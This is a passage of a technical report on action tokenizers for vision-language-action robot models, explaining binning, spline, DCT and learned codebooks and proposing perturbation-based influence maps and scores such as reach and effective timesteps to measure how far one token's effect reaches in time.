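# Measuring how far in time one action token's influence reaches in a robot's motion

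## How action tokens become robot motion, and what temporal locality means

An action token is a discrete symbol that stands for part of a robot's movement. The model controlling the robot outputs a sequence of these tokens, much as a language model outputs words, and a decoder converts the sequence into numbers that the robot can follow. Depending on the decoder's design, changing one token may alter a single number at a single moment or the whole next second of motion.

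Most of the models discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and output robot actions. The formal definition in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also requires a VLA to build on at least one large pretrained vision or language model. According to *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the early system RT-1 cut robot actions into discrete values, and its successor RT-2 connected action tokens to a pretrained vision-language model. This is attractive because a model can learn to move a robot through the same next-token prediction that taught it language. Here "action token" means only a code that a decoder turns into commands, though the survey uses the term for any intermediate output that guides the robot, even a written plan or a goal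 image.

### From token to motion

VLAs of this kind usually predict an action chunk, a block of consecutive commands with T timesteps and D action dimensions. An action dimension is one commanded quantity, such as a joint angle or the gripper opening. The running example is a chunk of 16 timesteps and 7 action dimensions (three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation, one for the gripper), which makes 112 numbers. At 15 commands per second, it lasts a little over a second, which is typical. *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that most tokenizers encode one to two seconds of motion at a time.

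An action tokenizer consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns recorded chunks from human demonstrations into tokens, and the policy (the model that chooses the robot's actions) learns to predict those tokens from images and instructions. When the robot runs, the tokenizer uses only its decoder. The policy generates tokens, usually one at a time with each conditioned on the earlier ones, and the decoder turns the finished sequence into a table of T by D numbers. These numbers are normally on a scale from about −1 to 1, and software rescales them to physical units. A controller then converts each command into motor effort, and the arm moves as far as its inertia, its joint limits and whatever it is touching allow. A command is therefore not the same as the movement it produces, and Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *ReAT* that the values their tokenizer handles are commands,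 not physical poses.

The robot often carries out only part of a chunk. *NAT* (Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang, 2026) defines the execution horizon as the number of commands the robot executes before the policy predicts again. Zhan and colleagues predict 32 steps and execute 16. If the running example had an execution horizon of eight, a token that affected only timesteps 9 to 16 would have no effect on the motion, because the robot would discard those commands.

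Commands can also be absolute or delta. An absolute command specifies a target, such as a joint angle of 40 degrees. A delta action specifies a change from the current position, such as two degrees more. Altering one delta action can therefore shift every later position, even if the later commands stay the same.

All this applies only where decoded tokens drive the robot, and in many newer VLAs they do not. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes several that output continuous numbers directly, including OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to the token-based OpenVLA. Others use tokens only as a training target. *SHAPE* (2026), a paper on learning dexterous manipulation from first-person human data, trains its model on tokens but executes a separate continuous output. When the tokens were decoded after 40,000 training steps, 15% of the robot test sequences failed to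 form a valid chunk.

### Four ways to build a token

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a token may encode an individual coordinate or a compressed segment of the action. Binning encodes each coordinate separately, while splines, cosine transforms and learned codebooks compress segments.

Binning divides the range of each action dimension into equal intervals, most often 256, and records which interval each number falls into. This produces one token per dimension per timestep, so the running example needs 112 tokens. Dong and colleagues calculate that a robot with seven action dimensions running at 15 commands per second needs 105 tokens every second.

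Spline tokenizers fit a smooth curve to each action dimension over the chunk and turn the curve's coefficients into tokens. BEAST, the main example, uses B-splines, which are curves built from overlapping humps. Each coefficient scales one hump and so shapes one stretch of the curve. As *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) points out, this method, like the cosine transform, compresses each dimension separately along the time axis. It therefore doesn't use correlations between dimensions.

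The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the 16 values of one dimension as 16 coefficients, each the weight of a cosine wave running through the chunk. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) scales and rounds these coefficients, which turns most of them into zeros, and orders them so that the low frequencies of all dimensions come first. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method also used in language models, then replaces frequent runs of integers with single tokens. The number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk.

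With a learned codebook, neural networks learn how to convert commands into tokens and back. An encoder network compresses the chunk into a few vectors, and vector quantization (VQ) replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned table. The index of that entry is the token. A decoder network rebuilds the commands from the entries. Some recent tokenizers round each vector's components to fixed levels instead of looking up the nearest entry, and some impose structure on the chunk in advance. *FASTer* (2025), for example, groups the chunk by time and by physical quantity, keeping position, orientation and gripper separate.

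The reason to compress at all is sequence length. Pertsch and colleagues trace the trouble with binning to the training objective. As the control rate rises, neighbouring values become nearly equal, the next token carries almost no new information, and the model can get a low training loss by copying the last one. The comparison by Zhan and colleagues on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, gives an idea of the stakes. With 32-step chunks, binning took 224 tokens and 381 milliseconds per prediction, and its policy succeeded in 12% of trials. FAST took about 51 tokens. Their own learned tokenizer took 8 tokens and 24 milliseconds, and succeeded in 71%. (Binning does much better in some other set-ups, so the 12% should not be read as a constant of the method.)

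### What temporal locality is

A token is temporally local if changing it, with the other tokens in its chunk held fixed, changes the decoded commands only within a span of a few timesteps. It is global if the changes run through the whole chunk. Locality is a matter of degree. In the running example, changing a binned token changes one number at one timestep, while changing a learned token may change all 112. This definition is the report's own. Dong and colleagues come close to the idea when they note that one wrong token can affect several actions in a chunk, but there seems to be no standard published score for temporal locality in robotics.

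The locality of a token's effect can depend on the token's context. The ReAT decoder of Zhan and colleagues, for example, combines each new token with a draft of the chunk built from the earlier tokens, so the same token can produce different corrections for different drafts. A measurement on one chunk may therefore not hold for the next. Locality also does not measure the size of a change, so a large change confined to timestep 8 is more local than a small one spread over all sixteen timesteps.

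Three other properties of tokenizers sound similar to locality, and token order is the easiest to confuse with it. Early tokens don't necessarily describe early motion. In *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (OAT; Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the first tokens give a coarse version of the entire chunk and later ones refine it. Training produces this order by cutting off the tail of the token sequence at random and requiring the decoder to rebuild the full chunk from the remaining prefix. The first of eight tokens can therefore affect timestep 16 as much as timestep 1. Liu and colleagues criticize binning for lacking a meaningful order, since its sequence merely lists timesteps and dimensions, but binned tokens are as local as tokens can be.

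Reconstruction accuracy measures how closely the decoder reproduces a chunk from the tokens the encoder chose for it. *ActionCodec* (2026) states that tokenizer design has mainly focused on this measure. Locality describes how far in time the motion changes when one of those tokens changes. Perfect reconstruction does not guarantee locality. Before rounding, the DCT is exactly invertible, so its reconstruction error is zero, but changing one coefficient changes a wave that spans the whole chunk.

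Reconstruction accuracy does not fully predict even whether the robot succeeds. Chen and colleagues trained policies on 22 learned tokenizers. Tokenizers with high reconstruction error reliably went with poor policies, but low error did not guarantee good ones. Within one group of tokenizers, error correlated positively with success on all three simulated tasks (0.35 to 0.50), so the less accurate tokenizers tended to do somewhat better. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to policies often generating token sequences unlike any in the demonstrations, for which standard training does not limit the error in the decoded actions. Their finding concerns the size of the error, and an average over all timesteps and dimensions hides where in the chunk the error occurs.

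Streaming, the ability to release actions before the chunk is complete, can also be confused with temporal locality. Jawaid and colleagues call a tokenizer streaming if every prefix of the token sequence determines a prefix of the actions that later tokens do not change. A new token therefore cannot alter commands the robot already has, but it may alter any number of later ones. Their tokenizer, NAT, represents 32 timesteps with four internal vectors of eight timesteps each and encodes them in 14 tokens. The robot can start moving after four tokens. However, one of those four is shared by the first two vectors, so it helps determine at least sixteen commands, and its influence may extend further because the decoder also uses earlier vectors.

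Locality does not guarantee streaming either. Suppose a policy lists the binned tokens of the running example one dimension at a time, with all sixteen values of the first dimension, then all sixteen of the second, and so on. Each token still sets exactly one number, but the first command is not complete until the 97th token, compared with the seventh in the usual timestep-by-timestep order.

### Why it matters for inspection

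Grant and colleagues write that when a VLA-driven robot fails, there is no principled way to find out why beyond watching what it does, whereas in traditional robotics an engineer can inspect the models of kinematics and control. Local tokens restore a small part of this ability to inspect. In the running example, with binned tokens listed timestep by timestep, token 52 sets only the third action dimension at timestep 8, and an analyst can tell this without running anything. Compressed tokens may not allow any such statement. Zhan and colleagues similarly complain that existing tokenizers often leave implicit what each token contributes to the reconstructed action.

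*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) uses token vocabularies to interpret the internals of two VLAs that differ in this way. OpenVLA uses binned tokens, and π0-FAST uses the DCT-based tokens of Pertsch and colleagues. Each neuron in certain layers of such a model adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, and projecting that vector onto the vocabulary gives a list of the tokens it makes more likely. For some neurons, the list contains recognizable groups of words. In simulation, holding groups of neurons related to "fast" at a constant activation moved the robot's hand about 28% further on average than doing the same with groups related to "slow". On a physical arm, the "slow" and "low" interventions changed the motion as hoped, but "fast" and "high" looked much like no intervention.

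This method works because words like "slow" already have a meaning, whereas action tokens don't. One example from Häon and colleagues is a first-layer neuron whose ten most favoured tokens are all numbered action codes, a pattern they class as non-semantic. Action tokens appear among the favoured tokens in every layer, and most often in the last. To find out what motion the neuron promotes, one has to decode those tokens using the tokenizer. A binned code stands for an interval of values, and its position in the sequence gives the dimension and the timestep. A FAST code stands for a run of rounded coefficients, so its link to a moment in the motion is much less direct. This gap between code and motion also matters to anyone who edits tokens directly, as Chan and Kao (2026) do with π0-FAST in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*.

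With any tokenizer, an analyst can run the decoder and read off the commands, which may well be enough to check whether a planned motion is safe. But the commands alone don't show which tokens produced them. Suppose the arm jerks at timestep 8. With binned tokens, exactly seven predictions set that command, tokens 50 to 56, and the analyst can examine the model's state when it made them. That wouldn't explain why the model predicted those values, but it narrows the search to seven places. With a learned code of eight tokens, all eight may have contributed to the jerk, and their shares are unknown until someone changes the tokens and measures the effect.

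## Changing one token and recording what the decoder does

The direct way to find those shares is to replace one token, run the decoder again and see which commands change. The technique comes from research on image tokenizers, which turn a picture into discrete codes and back. In *One-D-Piece*, Miwa, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) encoded images as sequences of tokens and swapped one token at a time for a random one. They decoded each altered sequence and measured how much each pixel changed from the original reconstruction, then averaged the results over the ImageNet validation images to make a heat map for each of 256 token positions. Replacing the first tokens changed the whole picture, while replacing the very last ones changed almost nothing. Some middle and late tokens mainly affected one region, although the tokenizer's design doesn't assign tokens to regions.

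In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on TiTok, a tokenizer that compresses an image into as few as 32 tokens. At a chosen position, they tried all 4,096 codes and kept the one that changed the image most. They found that single positions controlled properties of the whole image, such as background blur or lighting. In a conventional tokenizer, whose tokens form a grid over the image, the same kind of edit changes only one patch. The same distinction between global and local tokens applies to robot actions, where a token's influence extends over time instead of space.

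### From recorded chunk to influence map

For robot actions, the procedure needs a tokenizer and a set of recorded chunks, but no policy or robot. The version below is this report's own adaptation.

1. Encode a recorded chunk to get its tokens.
2. Decode those tokens unchanged. The resulting table of T by D commands is the clean reference.
3. Replace the token at one position and leave all the others as they are.
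4. Decode the altered sequence.
5. Subtract the clean reference from the new commands and square each difference.
6. Repeat with other replacements and other chunks, and average the squared differences separately for each timestep and action dimension.

The result is an influence map for that token position, with 16 rows and 7 columns in the running example. If the tokenizer uses binning and the analyst moves token 52 up by one bin, the third action dimension at timestep 8 changes by about 0.008 (the range from −1 to 1 divided by 256), and the other 111 cells are exactly zero. The analyst has to square the changes before averaging them, because otherwise a shift up and a shift down would cancel out and an influential token would seem to have no effect.

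The reference is the clean decoding because the difference between the altered decoding and the recorded action includes reconstruction error as well as the effect of the new token. In a compressed chunk, that error usually runs through all the timesteps, so even a token with a local effect would appear to affect the whole chunk. In *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the DCT tokenizer has a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.00909, which over 112 numbers comes to a total distance of about 1.0 per chunk. Moving one of its tokens by four levels changes the decoded chunk by only about 0.13. (Both distances are this report's calculations from the published averages.) Miwa and colleagues likewise compare each altered image with the clean reconstruction. The formula of Lao Beyer and colleagues compares it with the input image, which does little harm when the aim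 is to find the most visible edit, but would add reconstruction error to every map.

Some decoders take more than tokens, which complicates step 4. *X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also receives the robot's state just before the chunk and a code for the type of robot. Both must be identical in the two decodings, as must any random noise the decoder uses.

How many chunks the analyst needs depends on the decoder. One is enough if the decoder is linear, as with the DCT before any final limit on the commands, because shifting a coefficient by a given amount adds the same pattern to every chunk. The analyst needs many for ReAT, the tokenizer of Zhan and colleagues, because its corrections depend on the draft so far. Averaging the maps from these chunks can overstate a token's reach. Suppose a token moves timesteps 1 to 4 in half the chunks and timesteps 9 to 12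 in the other half. The averaged map covers eight timesteps, although no single change reached more than four, so the individual maps are worth keeping as well.

Changing one token can change what later tokens mean, even if their numbers stay the same. QinCo, one of the quantizers that Chen and colleagues test, generates each token's table of code vectors from the tokens before it. If an analyst changes the first token and leaves the second at number 40, number 40 now stands for a different vector. The map for the first token includes the effect of that different vector. The map therefore describes correctly what the decoder does, but not all of it is the content of the first token.

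In ActionCodec2, the streaming tokenizer of Dong and colleagues, each token specifies which action dimensions it fills and at which timesteps, counted from the token's own start, so an analyst can read its coverage from the vocabulary without an experiment. The decoder determines the start by placing each token at the earliest timestep that is still incomplete. Replacing a token with one that fills different dimensions or timesteps can therefore shift later tokens to other timesteps or make the sequence impossible to decode. Choosing a replacement with the same coverage avoids this.

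### What to put in the token's place

The map also depends on which token replaces the original. Moving to a neighbouring value is the gentlest choice, and for a binned token it resembles a small error that a policy might well make. Choosing the neighbour by token number assumes that the numbers follow the size of what the tokens encode. This holds for bins and separately rounded coefficients, but not for BPE's merged tokens or a learned codebook, where entries 17 and 18 may have nothing in common. Some tokenizers round each component of a vector to fixed levels and number the resulting grid points. Adding one to such a number may jump to a distant point, so the safe move is to change one component by one level.

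Substituting a random vocabulary entry requires no such order, so it works with any codebook. But the changes can be large. For a binned command in the middle of its range, a random bin moves the command by 0.5 on average, about 64 times as much as the neighbouring bin. Uniform random draws from a learned codebook also pick rare codes as often as common ones. On validation data, X-Tokenizer's encoder used 76.4% of the entries in its first-level codebook, with frequencies spanning four orders of magnitude. Nearly a quarter of uniform random draws would pick a code that the encoder never used there, and many of the rest would pick a very rare one.

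For learned tokens, the equivalent of changing to a neighbouring value is switching to the token with the nearest vector in the codebook. Chen and colleagues use a similar swap in training. Their method, Token Perturbation, replaces tokens at random positions with nearby candidates and trains the tokenizer to rebuild the original action. On the Robomimic simulation tasks, this alone raised average success from 65.4% to 72.0% when the robot executed four commands at a time. Using the nearest vector to measure a token's influence relies on nearby vectors decoding to similar motions, which a nonlinear decoder doesn't guarantee. The test would also make any tokenizer trained this way look better than it is, because the tokenizer would have practised on the same kind of swap.

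Deleting a token to test what it contributes changes more than that token. Removing one number from a list of binned values moves every later value up one place, so a gripper command may end up as a wrist rotation. Decoders that expect a fixed number of tokens can't run at all after a deletion. To measure sensitivity to the image tokens that a VLA takes in, *POKE* (2026) replaces each token with the average representation from the same camera, because deletion would also alter the sequence length and the computation that follows. An analyst could similarly replace an action token's vector with the average vector for that position, or with a blank.

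This kind of masking assumes that the decoder can interpret a vector that doesn't correspond to any token. A policy can't output such a vector, so the result shows what the decoder does without the token's information but is little guide to the errors a policy could make. Masking during training helps only if the decoder was trained on the masked sequences. Kang and colleagues mask 15% of their first-level codes, but they pass the masked sequence to a small auxiliary network that predicts the missing codes, so the action decoder isn't trained on sequences with gaps. OAT is a partial exception because its training cuts off the end of the sequence. An analyst can therefore remove its last tokens, but not one from the middle, without giving the decoder a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

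The replacement token can be copied from the same position in another recorded chunk. Every replacement is then a token the encoder produces at that position, and each is chosen about as often as the encoder produces it there. Lao Beyer and colleagues edit images this way. Copying a single token from a blurred picture blurred the background of another, even when the two had nothing else in common, but attempts to transfer an animal's pose worked only sometimes. Copying assumes that a token keeps its meaning when the tokens around it change. That is doubtful for codes that refine earlier ones, since a fine correction taken from one movement may make no sense when applied to another.

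All these replacements can produce sequences that no policy would generate, but a sequence's absence from the demonstrations doesn't reliably show that a policy wouldn't generate it. Chen and colleagues found that at least 96.2% of their policies' most likely predictions differed from the encoded demonstration, excluding two tokenizer–task pairs with degenerate codes. When they restricted the policies to sequences that occurred in the training data, success rates fell in 53 of 66 tokenizer–task pairs, by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points depending on the task. Many of the new combinations that policies generate are evidently useful.

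Chen and colleagues prove, however, that standard training doesn't limit the decoder's error on token sequences it hasn't seen. Replacing a token at random can create such a sequence, so the measured influence may partly reflect behaviour that training didn't constrain.

According to *TOAST* (2026), a frequency-based tokenizer that uses BPE can often encode the same rounded coefficients as several different token sequences, but ordinary training includes only one of them. Replacing a token can therefore produce a sensible motion in an encoding that the policy was not trained to predict. *TOAST* compares a policy's loss on the standard encoding with its loss on 63 alternatives for each chunk, and training on varied encodings reduced the difference to nearly zero. Whether a sequence is realistic thus depends on the policy as well as the tokenizer, and the policy's own predictions are the surest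 source of realistic errors.

### Gain measures how much, not where

The perturbation gain of Yang and colleagues is the closest published measurement to an influence map. They use the dimensions of the running example and compress the 112 numbers into 14 coefficients in three ways. The DCT version keeps the two lowest frequencies of each action dimension. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 14 patterns that account for most of the variation in the training data, which usually combine several action dimensions. An autoencoder is a small neural network that narrows from 112 values to 14 and widens again.

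The remaining steps are the same for all three methods. The tokenizer divides each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data, clips the result to plus or minus five and rounds it to one of 256 levels. It does not apply BPE, so every chunk has exactly 14 tokens and each token is one rounded coefficient. Neighbouring token values therefore stand for similar coefficients in all three methods. Without BPE, the DCT version represents only the first stage of FAST.

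To measure the gain, Yang and colleagues shift one token by 1, 2 or 4 levels in either direction and decode again:

G = ‖â(z + δz) − â(z)‖ / ‖δz‖

Here z is the list of tokens, δz is the shift and â is the decoded chunk. The double bars denote the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. G is therefore the total size of the change in the commands per level of shift. It is averaged over chunks, all 14 tokens and both directions. Even the largest shift is mild, about a sixth of a coefficient's standard deviation. The reference is the clean decoding, as in the procedure above.

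| Tokenizer | Reconstruction error (mean squared) | Gain at a shift of 4 | Success, first training run | Mean success, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.00834 | 0.0336 | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| DCT | 0.00909 | 0.0337 | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Autoencoder | 0.00528 | 0.0431 | 82.7% | one run only |

The success rates come from the same 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, fine-tuned separately for each tokenizer and tested in simulation on nine tasks it had trained on, with 50 starting positions per task. The autoencoder reconstructs actions best, with an error 37% below PCA's and 42% below the DCT's. But its average gain is 26.5 to 30.3% higher than theirs, so the robot's commands change more when a token is off by the same few levels. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal this weakness because it is measured only on tokens that the encoder chose.

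Gain doesn't predict success any better in this comparison. PCA and the DCT have practically the same gain, but their success rates differ by 6.2 percentage points in the first run. The autoencoder has the highest gain and a success rate between theirs. The success rates are also uncertain. Across three runs that differ only in the random seed, the DCT policies ranged from 81.6% to 90.7% and the PCA policies from 80.0% to 85.3%, and in one run PCA led by 2.7 points. The single autoencoder result of 82.7% falls inside both ranges, so its place in the ranking means little. On a tenth task, left out of training, all six PCA and DCT policies failed every time. Yang and colleagues suggest that predictability may also matter. The entropy of the DCT tokens was 0.75 bits lower than that of the PCA tokens, which makes them easier to predict.

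PCA and the DCT both build the chunk from orthonormal patterns, which helps explain their near-tie. Each pattern has length one and is at right angles to the others, so changing a coefficient by a given amount changes the standardized chunk by the same total amount, whatever the pattern looks like. The final gains could still differ, because the step per level varies between coefficients and the decoder converts the result back to action units. Patterns that each contained a single command at a single timestep would also be orthonormal, so a perfectly local tokenizer can have the same gain as one whose tokens change the whole chunk.

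A gain of 0.0336 at a shift of four levels gives a total change of 0.134. That could be one command changing by 0.134, all sixteen commands of one action dimension changing by 0.034 each, or all 112 numbers changing by 0.013 each. The robot would move differently in each case, but the gain is the same, so you need an influence map to distinguish them. For the two linear tokenizers, the maps follow from how the tokenizers are constructed. A DCT token affects a single action dimension at all sixteen timesteps, so it fills one column, while a PCA token generally spreads over several.

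This difference may matter in practice. Yang and colleagues compared PCA with the DCT across 20 combinations of token count and precision. PCA reconstructed better in 14, but the DCT did better whenever each token had only four levels. Their tentative explanation is that a coarse error in one PCA token affects several physical coordinates at once. A single gain figure can't test this explanation because it doesn't show where errors fall.

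### The reverse test

Kang and colleagues run the experiment in the other direction, disturbing the action and counting how many tokens change. For each of four tokenizers, they add small random noise to recorded actions, encode the clean and noisy versions, and compute the word error rate, a measure from speech recognition. This is the number of tokens substituted, inserted or deleted, divided by the length of the clean sequence, so it can exceed 1.

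| Tokenizer | Error rate at noise of 0.004 (standard deviation) | At 0.006 | At 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning (256 bins) | 0.454 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| FAST | 0.313 | 0.899 | 1.445 |
| RDT2 VQ | 0.325 | 0.439 | 0.549 |
| X-Tokenizer | 0.313 | 0.437 | 0.526 |

RDT2 VQ is a learned tokenizer with a single codebook. X-Tokenizer has the lowest rates, tied with FAST at the lowest noise level, but its lead over RDT2 VQ is small. FAST gets worse quickly as noise increases because slightly different coefficients can make BPE divide the whole sequence differently. In the one chunk that Kang and colleagues show in detail, most of X-Tokenizer's changes are in the codes for fine corrections, and the codes for coarse movement mostly stay the same.

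The share of tokens that change under noise doesn't measure how far a token's influence reaches. Binning is the clearest case, because its tokens are as local as possible, yet 45% of them change at the lowest noise level. This happens because the noise disturbs every command at once and the bins are narrow. The share also counts all changes equally, whether a command moves to the next bin or across its whole range. A tokenizer could even get a very low rate of change by ignoring the action. In two of the tokenizer–task pairs that Chen and colleagues studied, the encoder had reduced the entire training set to two token sequences. Noise would rarely change those tokens, but the policies trained on them never succeeded.

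The reverse test suits the purpose of Kang and colleagues' tokenizer. They use its tokens only as training targets, so it matters that two nearly identical demonstrations receive nearly identical labels. At run time, a separate part of the model outputs continuous commands, so the reach of a decoded token has no effect on the robot's motion.

A more targeted version would add noise only at timestep 8 and record which tokens change. This would show which timesteps affect the encoder's choice of each token. For binning, the result matches the influence map, but a learned tokenizer's encoder and decoder are separate networks, so the timesteps that determine a token can differ from the ones it affects when decoded. For example, the encoder might use all sixteen timesteps to choose a token that affects only four in the decoder's output. When decoded tokens drive the robot, the policy chooses them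 instead of the encoder, so a wrong token would affect only those four timesteps.

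## Turning an influence map into a score

An influence map for the running example contains 112 numbers per token position, too many to compare across tokenizers by eye. Ecologists, signal-processing engineers and computer-vision researchers already have formulas for measuring how concentrated or spread out a set of quantities is. This report proposes applying those formulas to action tokens, and its small worked examples are original calculations.

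Most of the scores start from shares. Add the squared changes in each row of the map to get e_t, the squared change at timestep t, and divide by the total E over all timesteps:

p_t = e_t / E

The shares add up to 1 and show where in time the change falls, whatever its size. For example, if changing a token moves one command by 3 at timestep 2 and by 1 at timestep 3 of a four-timestep chunk, the squared changes are 0, 9, 1 and 0. They total 10, so the shares at timesteps 2 and 3 are 0.9 and 0.1. Shares of the absolute changes would be 0.75 and 0.25, so squaring makes the token's influence look more concentrated. Miwa and colleagues add up absolute changes in their image test. Either choice works as long as it is the same for every tokenizer.

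### Commands in different units

Adding across a row makes sense only if the columns are comparable, and in raw units they aren't. Dong and colleagues use 5 millimetres and 0.02 radians as example tolerances for position and rotation. Converted to metres and radians and squared, these become 0.000025 and 0.0004, so two errors that an engineer might consider equally acceptable would differ by a factor of sixteen in the map.

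Scaling each dimension by its range in the training data removes the units, but one extreme demonstration can stretch the range and shrink every other change in that dimension. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates tiny changes in a dimension that hardly ever moves. For questions about the robot's motion, dividing each change by a physical tolerance seems better, because a value of 1 then means "just large enough to matter" in every dimension. This requires someone to choose the tolerances, but it makes that choice explicit.

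Subtracting components can overstate the difference between large rotations. Turns of 179 degrees and −179 degrees about the same axis lead to orientations only 2 degrees apart, but subtracting the angles gives 358 degrees. Dong and colleagues avoid this by measuring rotation error as the angle of the single rotation that takes one orientation to the other. For small delta actions, subtracting the components is close enough.

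The gripper command is hard to put on a common scale with the pose commands. Yang and colleagues scale the six pose commands to between −1 and 1 but leave the binary gripper command between 0 and 1. Suppose that changing a token shifts the three position commands by 0.05 at all sixteen timesteps and also flips the gripper command at one of them. The flip adds 1 to the total squared change, while the position shifts together add only 0.12. By the measure of effective timesteps defined below, this token scores 1.23, which is almost perfectly local, although it moves the arm throughout the chunk. Scoring the two separately gives 16 for the position commands and 1 for the gripper. For the gripper, it also makes more sense to count flips than to square differences. If the controller closes the gripper above 0.5, a change from 0.45 to 0.55 closes it, but a larger change from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect.

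### Counting the timesteps that change

Reach is the simplest score:

R(ε) = the number of timesteps at which at least one command changes by more than ε

With a threshold of 0.5, the token in the four-step example has a reach of 2, and with a threshold of 1.5 it has a reach of 1. A threshold of zero is rarely useful because changing one token tends to change every command from a neural decoder at least slightly, so almost every token would reach the whole chunk. Hurley and Rickard (2008) compare fifteen measures of how concentrated a list's total is in a few entries in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. They call the plain count of non-zero entries completely inappropriate for noisy data, and note that a count above a threshold depends crucially on the threshold.

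Research on image networks offers two ways to set the threshold. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied which input pixels noticeably affect one output, whereas an influence map shows how one input affects many outputs. They counted a pixel if its influence exceeded 4.55% of the centre pixel's. They found that influence usually falls off like a bell curve, so the area that matters is much smaller than the area the network's connections could reach. Likewise, a token may noticeably affect only a few timesteps even if the decoder's layers connect it to all sixteen. *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models* (2024) instead takes the threshold from the data. Where the influence values form two clusters, it puts the threshold in the trough between them. This is convenient for a single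 network, but two tokenizers would get different thresholds, so their reaches would not be comparable.

A fixed physical threshold keeps the comparison fair, although the right value depends on the task. Chen and colleagues added increasing noise to the action chunks of a continuous policy on three simulated Robomimic tasks. Success on Can and Square began to fall at fairly small errors, while success on Lift held up under much larger ones. Reporting reach at several thresholds is therefore safer than relying on one.

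Reach also depends on both how long an effect lasts and how large it is. Doubling every change in the four-step example raises the reach at a threshold of 1.5 from 1 to 2, although the pattern in time is the same. With delta actions, the threshold can miss the effect entirely. Sixteen commands that are each off by 1 millimetre in the same direction displace the hand by 16 millimetres, but at a threshold of 5 millimetres the reach is zero. Dong and colleagues found this kind of accumulation in FAST, which reproduced individual actions on LIBERO to within 1 millimetre but still drifted by about 40 millimetres per episode.

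### The shortest window

Instead of a threshold on the size of a change, one can fix the proportion of the change to be covered:

W = the smallest number of consecutive timesteps whose shares add up to at least 0.9

*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) uses the same idea for images and reports the smallest rectangle that holds a given proportion of a network's pixel influence. The large-kernel network RepLKNet-31 has wider influence than ResNet-101 at both 20% and 99%, but how much wider depends heavily on the proportion chosen. At 20%, RepLKNet-31's rectangle covers 16.3% of the image and ResNet-101's covers 0.9%, a ratio of about eighteen. At 99%, the figures are 98.6% and 22.4%, a ratio of little more than four.

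W's main advantage over reach is that it stays the same when all the changes double. However, a small shift in where the changes fall can make it jump. If 91% of the squared change falls at timestep 1 and 9% at timestep 16, the window is one timestep long. If two percentage points move from timestep 1 to timestep 16, the window becomes sixteen timesteps long. W also doesn't show how the change is distributed within the window, so a token that changes only the first and last of four timesteps gets the same W as one that changes all four equally. A token with equal effects at all sixteen timesteps has a W of 15 rather than 16, because fifteen timesteps already hold 94% of the squared change.

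### Effective timesteps and entropy

The effective number of timesteps avoids both the threshold and the jump:

N = 1 / Σ p_t²

For the shares 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.82 and N is about 1.22. Four equal changes have shares of 0.25 each, so N = 4. The score is easy to read because n equal changes always score n. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) applies the same rule to species, where a community of S equally common species should have a diversity of S. According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), ecologists call the formula for N the inverse Simpson concentration, and it belongs to a family called the Hill numbers. N is the Hill number of order 2. The Hill number of order 0 counts every species present, however rare, and higher orders give rare species less weight.

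Between them lies the number of order 1, which comes from Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t, and the effective number is e^H

In the example, H is 0.325 and e^H is 1.38, which is between the plain count of 2 and the N of 1.22. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) notes that the count is always the largest of the three and N the smallest, except when all the shares are equal and the three agree. The difference between e^H and N matters for tokens with one strong effect and a faint tail. Suppose 90% of the squared change falls at one timestep and the other fifteen timesteps split the remaining 10% evenly. N is 1.23, almost the same as in the example, but e^H rises to 1.81. Entropy is the better choice if small disturbances far from the main effect are a concern, while N is better if the analyst regards the tail as decoder noise.

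Hurley and Rickard include the reciprocal of N in their comparison, under the name κ₄, and it fails some of their tests. In one experiment with entries of 0 or 1, κ₄ hardly changed until nearly all the entries were zero. Taking the reciprocal removes that problem. When the number of equally affected timesteps falls from sixteen to eight, κ₄ rises only from 0.063 to 0.125, but N halves. N also fails their test that adding zeros to a list should make it count as more concentrated. That is an advantage here, because a token that changes four timesteps equally scores 4 whether the chunk has 16 steps or 32. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, passes all six tests. For a token that changes a single timestep, it is 0.94 in a 16-step chunk and 0.97 in a 32-step one, and neither figure translates into timesteps.

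Reordering the entries doesn't change the result of any of the fifteen measures. Hurley and Rickard treat this property as essential, but it is a defect for motion. Changes at the first and last of four timesteps give N = 2, and so do changes at the two middle ones. An engineer looking for the cause of a jerk would want to distinguish these cases, so concentration and contiguity need separate numbers, such as N and W.

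Reeve and colleagues describe an extension that could combine the two numbers. It counts similar species as partly the same, and one could treat neighbouring timesteps the same way. With a similarity of 0.5 between neighbours and zero otherwise, two equal changes side by side score 1.33, while two at opposite ends of the chunk still score 2. But two separate numbers are easier to check, because with the extension four equal changes in a row score about 2.3 instead of 4, and every result depends on an arbitrary similarity value.

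### Centre and spread in time

The centre is the average timestep, weighted by the shares, and the spread is the standard deviation around it:

μ = Σ t p_t

σ = √( Σ p_t (t − μ)² )

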